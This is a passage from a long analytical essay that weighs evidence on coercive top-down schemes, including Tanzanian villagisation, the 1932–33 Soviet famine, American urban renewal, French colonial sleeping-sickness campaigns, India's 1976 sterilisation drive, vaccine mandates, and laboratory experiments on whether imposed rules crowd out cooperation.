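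Göran Hydén's explanation is simpler, and Burton suspects that Schneider underrates it. Before 1974 officials had few ways to influence farmers. The government had abolished taxes on rural households, and it wouldn't use higher prices as a reward because it thought they would increase inequality. Once persuasion had failed, officials had little left except force. If Hydén is right, ideology caused the coercion as well as the plan, since a government less worried about inequality could have paid farmers to move.

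Lal objects that Scott and Schneider both treat the state as a single actor with a single outlook, when officials disagreed among themselves and villagers had their own ideas about what self-reliance meant. In the three villages she studied for a later book, she found experiences ranging from "minimally disruptive to extremely dramatic". This is a good reason not to treat ujamaa as one event, but it doesn't explain why the government turned to force.

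Ideology seems to explain the decision best. If officials had known more about soils, they would have chosen better sites but still moved people to them. If their careers hadn't depended on quick results, they would have moved fewer people and set up fewer villages for show. But the party would have left Ruvuma alone and let other villages grow as slowly as Ruvuma had only if its leaders had stopped believing that officials had to be in charge.

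### The Soviet famine and a planner who was not benevolent

In a commentary for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu responds to the suggestion that artificial intelligence could make central planning work by arguing that information isn't enough. His example is the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed five million Ukrainians and which he says was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocations. Stalin had enough information, he writes, and used it to take as much grain as he could, for political reasons and possibly out of a desire to devastate Ukraine.

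Acemoglu asserts this in a short opinion piece, and specialists disagree about Stalin's intentions. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), conclude that the leadership caused the famine through wrongheaded policies without wanting peasants to die. They note that Moscow lowered its grain demands several times and sent some relief. Michael Ellman, in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (2007), replies that this defines intent too narrowly. In his view, a ruler who exports grain to pay for machinery, certain that peasants will starve as a result, has starved them intentionally even if he only wanted the machinery.

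Statistical work has since made the benevolent reading harder to defend, at least for Ukrainians. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality* (2021), by Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian, found that death rates rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a region's population, even outside Ukraine. The state also planned to take more grain from regions where that share was higher. Ignorance about harvests alone would not explain why the quotas followed ethnic lines, though this pattern can't show whether planners wanted Ukrainians to die or only cared less about them.

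If Ellman and Acemoglu are right, the famine shows what a ruler with enough power may do to people whose lives he doesn't value. Someone with the same information who wanted the peasants to live would have left them more grain, as the Chinese government did for flooded provinces in 1954. On this reading, the famine can't show that benevolent overrides fail or how often they do, but it does support Acemoglu's narrower point that better information won't protect people from a ruler who means them harm. If Davies and Wheatcroft are right, the famine is closer to the Great Leap Forward and belongs with the failures of planners who misjudged what they were doing.

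### Urban renewal in American cities

Most historians have condemned American urban renewal, but its results were fairly good by the best available figures. The Housing Act of 1949 offered cities federal money to clear run-down districts and redevelop them. According to LaVoice, the stated goal was a decent home for every American family. Local agencies chose the areas, held public hearings and sought approval from the city government and then from Washington. They could force owners to sell through eminent domain, and they resold the cleared land, mostly to private developers.

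The federal government usually paid two thirds of a city's loss on the land. Suppose a city spent $9 million buying and clearing a district, then sold the site to a developer for $3 million. The federal government would pay $4 million of the $6 million loss, and the city the other $2 million. The developer would get the land for a third of what the public had spent on it.

That doesn't prove capture, because the site might not have fetched a higher price, and without compulsion a single owner could have held up the redevelopment of a whole block. But the arrangement gave cities and developers a reason to call a district blighted, and much of the burden fell on its residents. Collins and Shester (2011) report in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* that by mid-1966 cities had cleared or planned to clear over 400,000 homes, and more than 300,000 families had to move, about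 54% of them nonwhite. Planners set aside only about 35% of the cleared land for new housing. LaVoice notes that the demolition of many Black neighbourhoods raised suspicions that cities were using the programme to push Black residents out. City plans might help to test that suspicion, but Collins and Shester found no systematic collection of them when they searched the National Archives and asked the federal housing department.

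They measured the results instead. Comparing cities that received more money with cities that received less would be misleading, because a declining city might apply for more money and still end up worse off. They avoided this problem by using differences in state law. A city couldn't take part fully until its state passed a law allowing it to, and some states took years. Civic leaders in Dallas welcomed the programme in 1949, but Texas didn't pass its law until 1957.

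Across 458 cities, an extra $100 in grants per resident raised median family income in 1980 by an estimated 2.4% and median property values by 6.9%. The typical city received $122 per resident. Rural counties, which the programme didn't reach, did no better in the states that acted early than elsewhere, so faster statewide growth probably doesn't explain the cities' gains. Collins and Shester also found no sign that the gains came from driving out Black or less educated residents.

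The gains mostly disappear when measured across whole counties, so cities may have drawn people and businesses from their surroundings. What Works Growth's *How to evaluate estate renewal* adds that richer households could have replaced poorer ones of the same race and education, and that city-wide figures miss harm to particular neighbourhoods. Lowe Down's *Divided by Design?* breaks the results down by race and finds lasting improvements in income and poverty among Black populations. But census averages describe whoever lives in a place at the time, so they don't show what happened to families who had to leave.

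An average gain can hide large losses for a few families. In an invented town of 1,000 families that each earn $10,000 a year, the programme displaces 50 families, and each of them loses $3,000 a year, or 30% of its income. The other 950 each gain 2.4%, or $240. The town's total income still rises by $78,000 a year, an average of $78 per family.

Collins and Shester's results suggest that the programme partly achieved its planners' aim of reviving city centres, although Collins and Shester don't claim that it was the best way to help cities or that the losses of displaced people were unimportant. Many of the displaced families would presumably have called it a failure, and both judgements could be right because they are about different people. Compulsion was also useful because it helped cities assemble land that bargaining might never have brought together. As with the oxen in China, some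 of the harm came from the terms. Cities could have shared the gains by compensating the people they moved more generously.

### What picked cases can prove

Scholars often study schemes because they went wrong, which limits what they can learn about why schemes fail. Suppose planners are overconfident in 80 out of 100 overrides, 20 of the 100 fail, and overconfidence makes no difference. On average, 16 of the 20 failures will have an overconfident planner, but so will 64 of the 80 successes. Someone who reads only about the failures may conclude that overconfidence caused them.

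In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that critics of top-down planning keep using the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brazil's planned capital Brasilia, and the New York planner Robert Moses. He offered other cases that a critic could describe in equally sinister terms, including compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the interstate highways and coronavirus lockdowns. He also thinks the United States did badly on climate change by leaving the decision to politics instead of experts. He was asking whether James Scott's book shows that top-down schemes never work or merely collects "rare man-bites-dog style cases", not arguing that experts should rule.

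The economist Glen Weyl, whose essay Alexander was criticising, replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* that he had used newer examples, such as a privatisation of public resources that economists helped to design. He added that it was wrong to call desegregation a technocratic invention when communities had campaigned for it for decades. He also thought the pandemic counted against technocracy, because Taiwan had done best under leaders who included a critic of the technocratic style. In *On Scott contra Weyl*, another blogger agreed that Alexander's examples were bad.

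Weyl's replies weaken the list but leave vaccination on it. A better reply is that most of these successes weren't benevolent overrides. The courts desegregated schools to protect Black children's rights, not to benefit the towns that resisted. Highways helped travellers, often at the expense of the people who lived in their path. Compulsory vaccination is a real counterexample, because it protects the person vaccinated as well as everyone else. But it suits a planner unusually well, because a vaccine works much the same way for nearly everybody, whereas the best place to farm differs from one valley to the next.

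Alexander also picked his cases, and we can't learn how often overrides fail from a handful of chosen successes or from three chosen failures. To find out, somebody would have to list overrides without first looking at how they turned out. Collins and Shester did something similar for a single programme by studying nearly every American city above a certain size, and they judged it much more favourably than writers who had concentrated on the worst projects.

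Cases chosen because they failed can still show how a particular disaster happened and rule out some explanations of it. The Ruvuma case proves that a government can know of a successful voluntary scheme and still prefer one it controls, though it can't show how common this is.

The documents are also a problem because some come from the people in charge of the programmes. Much of the evidence for Nyerere's aims comes from his own speeches and from newspapers that his party or government ran. The claim that every federal dollar spent on urban renewal attracted more than five private dollars comes from William Slayton, who ran the programme. Official statistics have similar weaknesses. The 80% of rural Tanzanians in registered villages probably include many who already lived in large villages, and some of the officials responsible for filling the villages faked results. A census in 1978 found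 an even higher share, so the total wasn't simply invented, but the total doesn't show how many people moved.

It is even harder to establish whether a planner was sincere, because a cynic would make the same speeches. The best evidence is something the planner did that would have been pointless or against his interests if he hadn't meant what he said. Mao's cut in grain land was evidence of this kind. Tanzania's ban on second incomes for its leaders is weaker evidence of good intentions, because it cost them money only if they obeyed it. The closure of the Ruvuma association suggests the opposite, because someone who cared only about the villagers would have kept it open, although a sincere man might also have closed it if he believed villagers would do better in the long run under the party's guidance. The documents don't always show whether officials acted from a love of authority or a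 sincere belief in its benefits, and the officials themselves may not have known.

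## What forced medical campaigns left behind

Officials' papers may show what they wanted, but they reveal little about how people feel about an override decades later. Researchers can sometimes learn this from natural experiments, in which some places happened to be exposed to a policy and others were not. Several of the best concern medicine, because people who stop trusting doctors can act on their distrust by refusing a blood test or leaving a child unvaccinated.

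### Two bad drugs for sleeping sickness

Sleeping sickness is a deadly parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies. In 1921 the French army began sending mobile teams through Cameroon to find and treat it, and from 1927 similar teams toured French Equatorial Africa, which is now Chad, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) reports that the teams often held villagers at gunpoint during examinations, which could include a spinal tap. In 1928 they examined 663,971 people in Cameroon alone and diagnosed the disease in 17% of them.

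The French wanted to save lives, but they also worried about losing workers and competed with other colonial powers for scientific prestige. Well into the 1930s they relied on atoxyl, an arsenic compound that worked in the early stage of the disease but could hasten death in the later stage. The dose that cleared the parasite was close to a lethal one, and up to 20% of patients went partly or completely blind. Teams injected people even without knowing that they were infected.

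Other colonial powers had given up atoxyl a decade earlier, so the French could have known better. But atoxyl cost about a seventh as much as the next cheapest drug, and its worst effects usually appeared after the team had left. A less toxic alternative could cause an abscess straight away if the nurse's needle wasn't clean. The health service therefore had a reason to prefer the drug that did more damage, which fits the bad-incentives explanation.

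After the Second World War the French adopted a new drug, Lomidine, which they believed would protect healthy people for about six months, and they set out to inject whole populations. The drug did not prevent the disease, but it temporarily reduced the number of parasites in the blood, which could have made it look effective to doctors who judged success by blood tests. At first the French may simply have been ignorant.

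The injections also killed people. In November 1954 a team injected over 500 people near Yokadouma, in eastern Cameroon, and more than 300 of them soon developed gas gangrene, as Sophia Newman recounts. The historian Reuben Loffman (2018) puts the death toll at 28. Lachenal's *The Lomidine Files* (2017), the main history of the drug, blames contaminated injections.

French doctors seem to have known that Lomidine was risky. They obtained signed consent from French citizens, while Africans had to take it, sometimes by force. Loffman explains that doctors thought of Europeans as individuals and Africans as a collective, so the supposed benefit to everyone else could obscure a few African deaths. Some said so openly. Lowes and Montero quote a 1958 report in which Neujean defended preventive campaigns on the grounds that "we consciously sacrifice individuals in front of the collective problem".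 Better information about side effects would not have changed the mind of someone who already accepted them, but proof that the drug prevented nothing might have, since it would have removed the supposed justification for the deaths.

Officials made that proof harder to assemble. Their inquiries after Yokadouma blamed African medical staff and treated protests as a threat to colonial order, and officials filed the inquiries in a way that kept later heads of the health service from learning about them. Lachenal calls the doctors' confidence *bêtise*, roughly pig-headedness, and *Thought Provokers* quotes his description of their "enthusiastic and amnesic foolishness". The enthusiasm fits the ideology diagnosis, but officials caused some of the amnesia deliberately. A new head of the service could be sincerely unaware of the earlier deaths because his predecessors had hidden the evidence.

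### Fewer vaccinations two generations later

Lowes and Montero used the annual reports that colonial governments sent to France to work out how often the teams had visited each area over thirty years. They then used health surveys from 1994 to 2014 to measure how many of nine standard vaccine doses children under five had received, and whether people refused a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. They treat refusal as a sign of distrust.

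Children had received about 53% of the doses on average. Lowes and Montero report that the teams visited areas for an average of fifteen years. In areas with that many years of visits, the share of doses received was 5.8 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar areas with no visits, and the share of people refusing the blood test was 5.4 points higher. The difference in refusals is large, since only 4.8% of people refused overall.

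This could be misleading if the teams chose areas where people already distrusted outsiders. Lowes and Montero therefore used how well the soil suits cassava compared with millet, which affected where the teams went but shouldn't affect trust today. Women soaked cassava in rivers, where tsetse flies live. Cassava also yields about four times as many calories per acre as millet, so farmers cleared less of the bush that shelters the flies. Both made sleeping sickness more likely, which led the teams to visit more often.

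Fifteen years of visits lowered vaccination by an estimated 12.5 points and raised refusals by an estimated 8.2 points, based only on the differences in visits that the soil predicts. The refusal estimate is much firmer than the vaccination estimate, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance and shrinks to about 4 points, with a wide margin of error, if the controls for education and wealth are left out.

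Cameroon provides a useful check because Britain governed a strip of it along the Nigerian border and ran no similar campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old colonial boundary, areas with soil suited to cassava had fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but not on the British side. General differences between French and British rule can't explain this pattern on their own. Any other explanation would have to involve something besides medicine that varied with cassava soils on only one side of the boundary.

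People in heavily visited areas were as likely as others to have a clinic nearby but more likely to have had no contact with one in the past year. They trusted neighbours, police, courts and other institutions no less than others did. Similarly, World Bank health projects did worse in these areas, but the Bank's other projects did not. Average exposure lowered a health project's rating by about one grade, from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory". This estimate comes from only 215 rated projects, about a third of which Lowes and Montero classify as health projects.

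Most of the people who refused blood tests were too young to remember the campaigns, so somebody must have passed the distrust on. In a 2004 survey in Cameroon, the number of campaign visits to a person's own ethnic group predicted refusal about twice as strongly as the number to neighbouring groups. This suggests that parents passed on more of the distrust than neighbours did, though the sample is too small to be sure. A song from the 1950s is about the pain of the injections and the policemen's blows. According to the man who collected it in 2005, whom Lachenal cites, people sang it for courage because many others had fled. In a 1945 report from the Congo, by contrast, the French government was told that the great majority complied "in good grace".

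### India's sterilisation drive

India had promoted family planning since 1951, on the theory that slower population growth would make the country richer. It had set targets and paid people to accept sterilisation since the 1960s, but mostly avoided force. That changed after June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. In April 1976 her government announced that states could make sterilisation compulsory.

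Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe how the pressure worked. The central government gave each state a sterilisation quota based on its past record and tied aid to results. States could withhold pay and promotions from employees, including teachers, until they were sterilised or had got a set number of other people sterilised. Families needed a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care. Officials who did well received gold medals, and those who resisted faced a government that was imprisoning its critics. Indira Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government post, toured the districts to push for more sterilisations.

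Doctors in India sterilised 8.3 million people in 1976–77. Of these, 6.2 million were men, up from about 1.5 million the year before. An official commission later reported that doctors had operated on 548 unmarried men and that nearly 2,000 men had died after botched surgery. Voters removed Prime Minister Indira Gandhi from office in 1977.

The drive also failed by its own standard. Singh and Vincent found no evidence that it reduced fertility. They don't say exactly why, but many of the men who had vasectomies may already have had all the children they wanted. Their average age was about 35, and officials put the most pressure on couples with two or three children. As with the Chinese grain reports, officials could raise the sterilisation count without achieving what it was meant to measure.

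Pelras and Renk (2021), in *Sterilizations and immunization in India*, asked whether parents avoided other medical services after the forced sterilisations. They measured coercion by how far each state exceeded its sterilisation target, and compared children born before the Emergency with younger siblings born after it. Suppose that in a heavily coerced state the share of children given a vaccine fell from 40% of the older siblings to 36% of the younger ones, while in a lightly coerced state it rose from 40% to 42%. The estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points, because vaccination fell by 4 points where it would otherwise have risen by 2.

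For each standard deviation of extra coercion, children born afterwards were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine and 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Hospital births also fell, though that result is less robust. Comparing children within villages instead of families produced similar results.

Siblings share a mother, so her religion or schooling can't explain the difference between them, but a change in the health service could. Clinics that had spent a year trying to meet quotas may have vaccinated fewer children afterwards, perhaps because staff had left or stopped visiting hostile villages. Pelras and Renk had no direct measure of trust, and they call distrust one coherent explanation. They found stronger effects where parents could read, but not among the poor and minorities, whom officials had targeted more heavily. This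 suggests that people reacted to news of the drive as well as to what had happened to them.

Pramod Kumar Sur has linked the same drive to lower vaccination and less trust in government doctors about four decades later. Because coercion wasn't random, he used each state capital's distance from Delhi to predict how intense the drive would be. Pelras and Renk object that this compares northern India with southern India, which differ in many other ways that could affect how people use health services. They are right, and their own short-term comparison is more convincing, but it can't show that the effect lasted forty years.

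Singh and Vincent found much wider effects. They compared crime in 199 districts from 1972 to 2013, counting a district as highly coerced if its share of sterilised couples rose by more than the median during the drive. After 1976 these districts had about 17% more murders and 33% more reported rapes than would otherwise have been expected. The extra murders persisted until 2006. Men in the worst-affected districts were also less satisfied with their lives, and people there were more accepting of violence against wives. Most people arrested decades later were children or not yet born in 1976, so Singh and Vincent suggest that the drive humiliated men and that later generations absorbed the resulting attitudes.

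This comparison warrants caution. Reported rapes roughly quadrupled across the whole sample after the Emergency, so even small differences in how willing women were to report rape, or police to record it, could affect the results. Murder figures are more reliable, but the comparison has only four years of data from before the drive, and the most coerced districts were already less literate.

The measure of coercion is based on proportional growth in sterilisations, so a low starting point can distort it. If one district goes from 1% of couples sterilised to 5%, and another from 3% to 9%, the first counts as highly coerced and the second doesn't, although the second drive reached more people. In one of Singh and Vincent's checks, districts with many sterilisations in 1976–77 later had more murders and rapes, which supports their finding. But districts that already had many in 1975–76 later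 had fewer of these crimes, and that difference was at least as large. Part of the main result may therefore reflect whatever had made sterilisation rare in some districts before the Emergency, such as poor public services. The results still hold when Singh and Vincent use the increase in percentage points, which is less sensitive to a low starting point.

### Force or injury?

| Study | What it compares | Main finding | Main doubt |
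|---|---|---|---|
| Lowes and Montero | Areas of Central Africa with more and fewer visits | Fewer vaccinations, more refused blood tests | Vaccination estimate is fragile |
| Pelras and Renk | Siblings and village children born before and after the drive | Fewer vaccinations within a few years | Health services may have changed too |
| Sur | Indian states nearer to and farther from Delhi | Less vaccination and trust decades later | North and south differ in other ways |
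| Singh and Vincent | Indian districts with faster and slower growth in sterilisation | More murders and reported rapes | Short record before 1976 |

The studies differ on how far the damage spread. Lowes and Montero found that people in Central Africa lost trust in medicine but apparently in nothing else, while Singh and Vincent trace effects on marriage and murder. Both could be right, because a vasectomy threatened men's standing in the family in a way that an injection did not. But Lowes and Montero didn't study violence, and Singh and Vincent didn't ask about trust in courts or neighbours, so it is hard to tell whether the campaigns' effects really differed.

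A bigger problem is that every one of these campaigns was forced and also harmful, or at least unwanted. A villager whose brother went blind after an injection had reason to distrust doctors even if his brother had volunteered. Lowes and Montero list force, side effects and useless drugs as likely causes of distrust but don't try to separate them. French Cameroon had error and compulsion and British Cameroon had neither, so comparing them gives only the total loss, *a* + *c* + *j*.

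Other cases show that harm or deceit can reduce trust in medicine even without force. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis without treating them, and misled them about their care. The researchers didn't take the men by force, yet Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found that Black men's trust in medicine and use of health care fell after the study became public in 1972. In Pakistan, the news in 2011 that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign to look for Osama bin Laden gave the Taliban material for propaganda. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, whose work Pelras and Renk describe, found that fewer parents then had their children vaccinated. Force may still add to the loss of trust, but a fall in trust after a campaign that was both forced and harmful doesn't prove that force caused it.

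In India, the injury and the force are even harder to separate for many of the men. Whether a vasectomy harms a man depends on whether he wants more children, and the men who did would have refused if they could. Apart from botched operations, most of the damage therefore belongs in *j*, the joint loss.

Singh and Vincent's data allow one rough comparison between voluntary and forced sterilisation. In 1972–73 India carried out an unusually large number of vasectomies under a voluntary programme that paid participants. Districts with many sterilisations that year had no later rise in rapes and, if anything, slightly fewer murders, which suggests that the operation alone doesn't make a district more violent. But the volunteers presumably wanted the operation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coercion from the effect of an unwanted sterilisation. Singh and Vincent included these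 figures only as a control.

### Compulsory vaccines that people needed

Childhood vaccines help nearly everyone who takes them, so requiring them comes closer to isolating *c*, the harm from compulsion itself. Every American state requires certain vaccines before a child can start school, though most let some parents opt out. The requirement is an override, since parents can't easily refuse school altogether, but it is a mild one.

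Enforcing school vaccination rules has often worked quickly. During a measles outbreak in the 1970s, Alaska began enforcing its rule and sent home 7,418 of its 89,109 pupils. A month later fewer than 51 were still excluded, according to Walter Orenstein and Alan Hinman's *The immunization system in the United States* (1999). Most of these parents evidently had no strong objection and just hadn't got round to vaccinating their children. The rule took very little away from them, and theory predicts the least resentment in such cases.

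California applied compulsion to a less willing group of parents when it abolished vaccine exemptions for personal beliefs in 2016. Nyathi and colleagues' *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (2019) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends, and estimated that measles vaccination rose by about 3 percentage points. Medical exemptions also rose slightly, probably in part because some parents evaded the rule by finding a sympathetic doctor.

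People may comply with a vaccine requirement but still distrust or resent it. If so, they would probably avoid vaccines that remain optional. Christopher Carpenter and Emily Lawler looked for this in *Direct and Spillover Effects of Middle School Vaccination Requirements* (2019), which studied state rules requiring a whooping cough booster. The rules raised uptake of the booster and reduced whooping cough. Uptake of two vaccines the rules didn't cover, against meningitis and human papillomavirus, also rose, probably because a child who visits a doctor for one injection can easily get another. Resentment may still have put some people off the optional vaccines, but not enough to outweigh this convenience.

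Lawler's earlier work on hepatitis A found that official recommendations raised vaccination among young children by at least 20 percentage points, and that school or childcare requirements added about another 8. If the doctors' advice was sound, compulsion helped, but less than advice did.

### Why studies of Covid-19 rules disagree

Covid-19 was a harder test because many more people strongly objected to the vaccine. In *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake* (2022), Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues studied rules that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. Canadian provinces announced these rules at different times, and one week after an announcement, first doses had risen by more than 60%. They also estimated that by the end of October 2021 the rules had raised the share of people vaccinated by 8 percentage points in France, 12 in Italy and nearly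 5 in Germany.

In *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake* (2022), Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared six countries with weighted averages of countries without certificates. They too found increases in France and Italy, as well as in Israel and Switzerland, but none in Germany. The two studies disagree about Germany partly because Karaivanov and colleagues projected forward from the country's own earlier trend, while Mills and Rüttenauer compared it with other countries over the same period. They found the largest effects where uptake had been low, which makes sense because certificates can't raise uptake among people who are already vaccinated.

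American state mandates look less successful. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) found little sign that the mandates changed Covid-19 vaccination. States with mandates later had lower uptake of Covid-19 boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned such requirements, especially where fewer people had been vaccinated to begin with. Crowding out and reactance would be expected to cause this kind of lasting harm, and it occurred with a vaccine that was good for most of the people who took it.

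But most of these mandates covered only certain workers, such as state employees and hospital staff, so they could hardly have changed a whole state's vaccination rate by much. It is puzzling, then, that they would put the general public off flu vaccines, unless the political fight over mandates did so. The comparison also can't show whether mandates lowered uptake or bans raised it, perhaps by reassuring people that nobody would force them. States that chose mandates differed in many other ways from states that banned them, though one might have expected the states with mandates to vaccinate more.

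Uptake figures can also omit workers who leave their jobs because of a mandate. In 2021, England required care home workers to be vaccinated, and Sourafel Girma and David Paton estimate that this reduced staffing by 3% to 4%. If the remaining staff had too much work, residents may have lost some of the protection the rule was meant to give them.

The studies show that compulsion can achieve its aim when the treatment is sound, and that it doesn't always make people avoid other vaccines. They don't show that *c* is zero. The Covid-19 studies followed people for months or a few years, whereas Lowes and Montero measured effects half a century later. School requirements have lasted long enough to study over such a period, but every state has them, so there is no comparison group that grew up without any. Being kept out of a restaurant is also much milder than being held down by a soldier for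 an injection. That difference may explain why vaccine mandates left less distrust than the French campaigns, and it might have done so even if the French doctors had been injecting something useful.

In 1973–75, during the last years of smallpox in South Asia, vaccination teams in India and Bangladesh sometimes broke into homes at night and vaccinated people who were struggling to get away. The vaccine worked, and the campaign had eliminated smallpox from both countries by the end of 1975. The historian Paul Greenough describes the raids in *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages of the South Asian smallpox eradication campaign* (1995), and warns that such methods can leave resentment that makes people less willing to accept the next vaccination campaign. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing villages that the teams raided with villages where people accepted the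 vaccine willingly. Such a comparison would now be difficult in India, because the sterilisation drive began only a year later and reached some of the same states.

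## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to imposed rules

Even in 1975, it would have been hard to compare the raided villages with willing ones, because the vaccination teams presumably broke into houses where people already distrusted them. An experimenter can avoid that problem by keeping a rule the same and letting chance decide whether participants choose it or have it imposed on them. The rules in such experiments are trivial compared with forced vaccination, and most participants are students playing for small sums, but cause and effect are much easier to identify.

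### A fine that people chose or had imposed on them

Pranab Bardhan found that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they drew up themselves. Having a say may make people more willing to obey, or cooperative villages may just be more likely to draw up their own rules. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

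The experimenters divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of the first ten rounds, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with a random member of their group. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator 10. A player therefore earned more points by defecting, whatever the other player did, although both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. By the tenth round, only 7% were cooperating.

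The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's points from 60 to 48. With the fine, cooperating with a cooperator earns 2 points more than defecting, but defecting against a defector still earns 30 points more than cooperating. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worthwhile when 2*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), so the fine works only if students are nearly certain (above about 94%) that their partner will cooperate.

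After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won. If it didn't, the computer decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, and then played ten more rounds.

Everyone voted, even in the groups whose votes the computer ignored, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. Chance determined whether the group or the computer made the decision, so a difference between these students couldn't come from the kind of people they were. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote.

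| How the student voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer left the fine out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All students | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among students who wanted the fine, 82% cooperated if their group had chosen it and 58% if the computer had imposed it. Both sets got the rule they had voted for, so the second set had lost only their say in the decision. The difference lasted for the rest of the experiment. Among students who had voted against the fine, cooperation at first did not depend on whether their classmates or the computer had overruled them, though only 17 of these students were in groups that chose the fine.

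Most of the fine's effect remained when it was imposed rather than chosen. For a typical mix of voters in a group that chose it, the fine raised cooperation by 36 percentage points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when the group did. Groups with a vote can also reject a good rule, and 20 of the 38 groups whose votes counted did so. Imposing the fine on every group would therefore have worked about as well as letting every group vote. Across all 38 groups, cooperation averaged about 43% in the first round after the vote and 37% over all ten rounds, compared with 50% and 33% where the computer imposed the fine.

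The students might have been responding to information rather than to having a say. If a group adopted the fine, its members could infer that at least two of the four had voted for it, and so might expect more cooperation. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 148 more students. The computer now ignored most of the votes but told students whether at least two people in their group had supported the fine. Supporters who knew this, and had the fine imposed on them, cooperated 62.5% of the time, compared with 82% before. By that measure, information explains only about a fifth of the gap, though the comparison is a little weak because the 82% came from sessions held three years earlier.

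The gap appeared only among supporters with lower maths scores, among whom it was 49 points. Supporters with higher scores cooperated about 77% of the time whoever had chosen the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues treat this as evidence against the information explanation, since people with higher scores should have drawn the inference more quickly. But it also suggests that many people hardly cared who made the rule. Either reading could be wrong because the groups are small.

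A later paper, *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019), presents a method that doesn't require people to vote and then have their votes ignored. This matters outside the laboratory, where researchers rarely know how people would have voted on a rule imposed on them. The method uses only the votes of groups that did choose, and corrects for the fact that supporters are overrepresented in groups that adopt a policy. In the combined data from the earlier experiment, supporters were 75% of the students in groups that chose the fine but only 53% of all the voters whose votes counted. In the groups that chose the fine, supporters cooperated 80% of the time and opponents 40%. Weighting these rates by the 53% gives 61%, compared with 48% where the computer imposed the fine, so the effect of choosing is about 13 points. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 22 points.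 The correction works only if people vote independently of the rest of their group, which is plausible for strangers at computers but much less so for neighbours.

Dal Bó and colleagues then applied the method to a task in which nobody's pay depended on anyone else. At the University of York, 216 students spent twenty minutes adding up numbers, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how to be paid, and the computer chose for the others. With the same mix of voters, students got 44.6 sums right if their group had chosen the piece rate and 41 if the computer had. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as a fifth of their output.

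Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that choosing a rule may matter mainly when people have to guess what others will do, because a vote helps them trust each other. If so, voting on a rule matters for a fishery or a collective farm, but much less for a seat-belt law or a tax on fatty food, since a seat belt protects a driver whether or not other drivers wear theirs. The best evidence that imposing a rule makes it less effective would then have little bearing on rules that protect people from their own mistakes.

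### Control from above and from outside

Unlike the computer at Brown, an employer who sets rules for a worker has an opinion of him, and the worker may take offence. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one person, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. Another, the principal, received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave him free or force him to give a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions. A selfish agent would give nothing unless forced, so on standard economic assumptions the principal should always impose the minimum.

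Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 5, they gave about 25 points on average if the principal left them free and about 12 if he imposed it. With a minimum of 20, the averages were nearly equal because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. The weak rule reduced average giving more than the strong one, as crowding-out theory suggests it might.

Most agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Another version of the experiment supports the distrust explanation. Agents had the same options in both versions, but they gave more when the minimum of 10 was simply one of the experiment's rules than when a principal had chosen to impose it.

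The finding has only partly held up. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not so much less that the principal would have done better without control. So there is fairly good evidence that some people resent control and act on it, but not that control generally backfires.

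For *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis studied a similar question in three villages in rural Colombia. In a game played in groups, each villager decided how much time to spend gathering firewood in a shared forest, knowing that everyone's gathering damaged the local water supply. The problem was familiar to the villagers, since many of them relied on nearby forests. After some rounds without a rule, members of some groups could talk to each other between rounds. Other groups faced a limit imposed from outside, set at the level that was best for the group and enforced with occasional inspections and a fine.

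In one experiment, villagers faced a limit on gathering firewood that should have left everyone better off. At first they gathered less, but after a few rounds they were gathering more and behaving more selfishly than they had without a rule. Groups that had no rule but could talk to each other did better.

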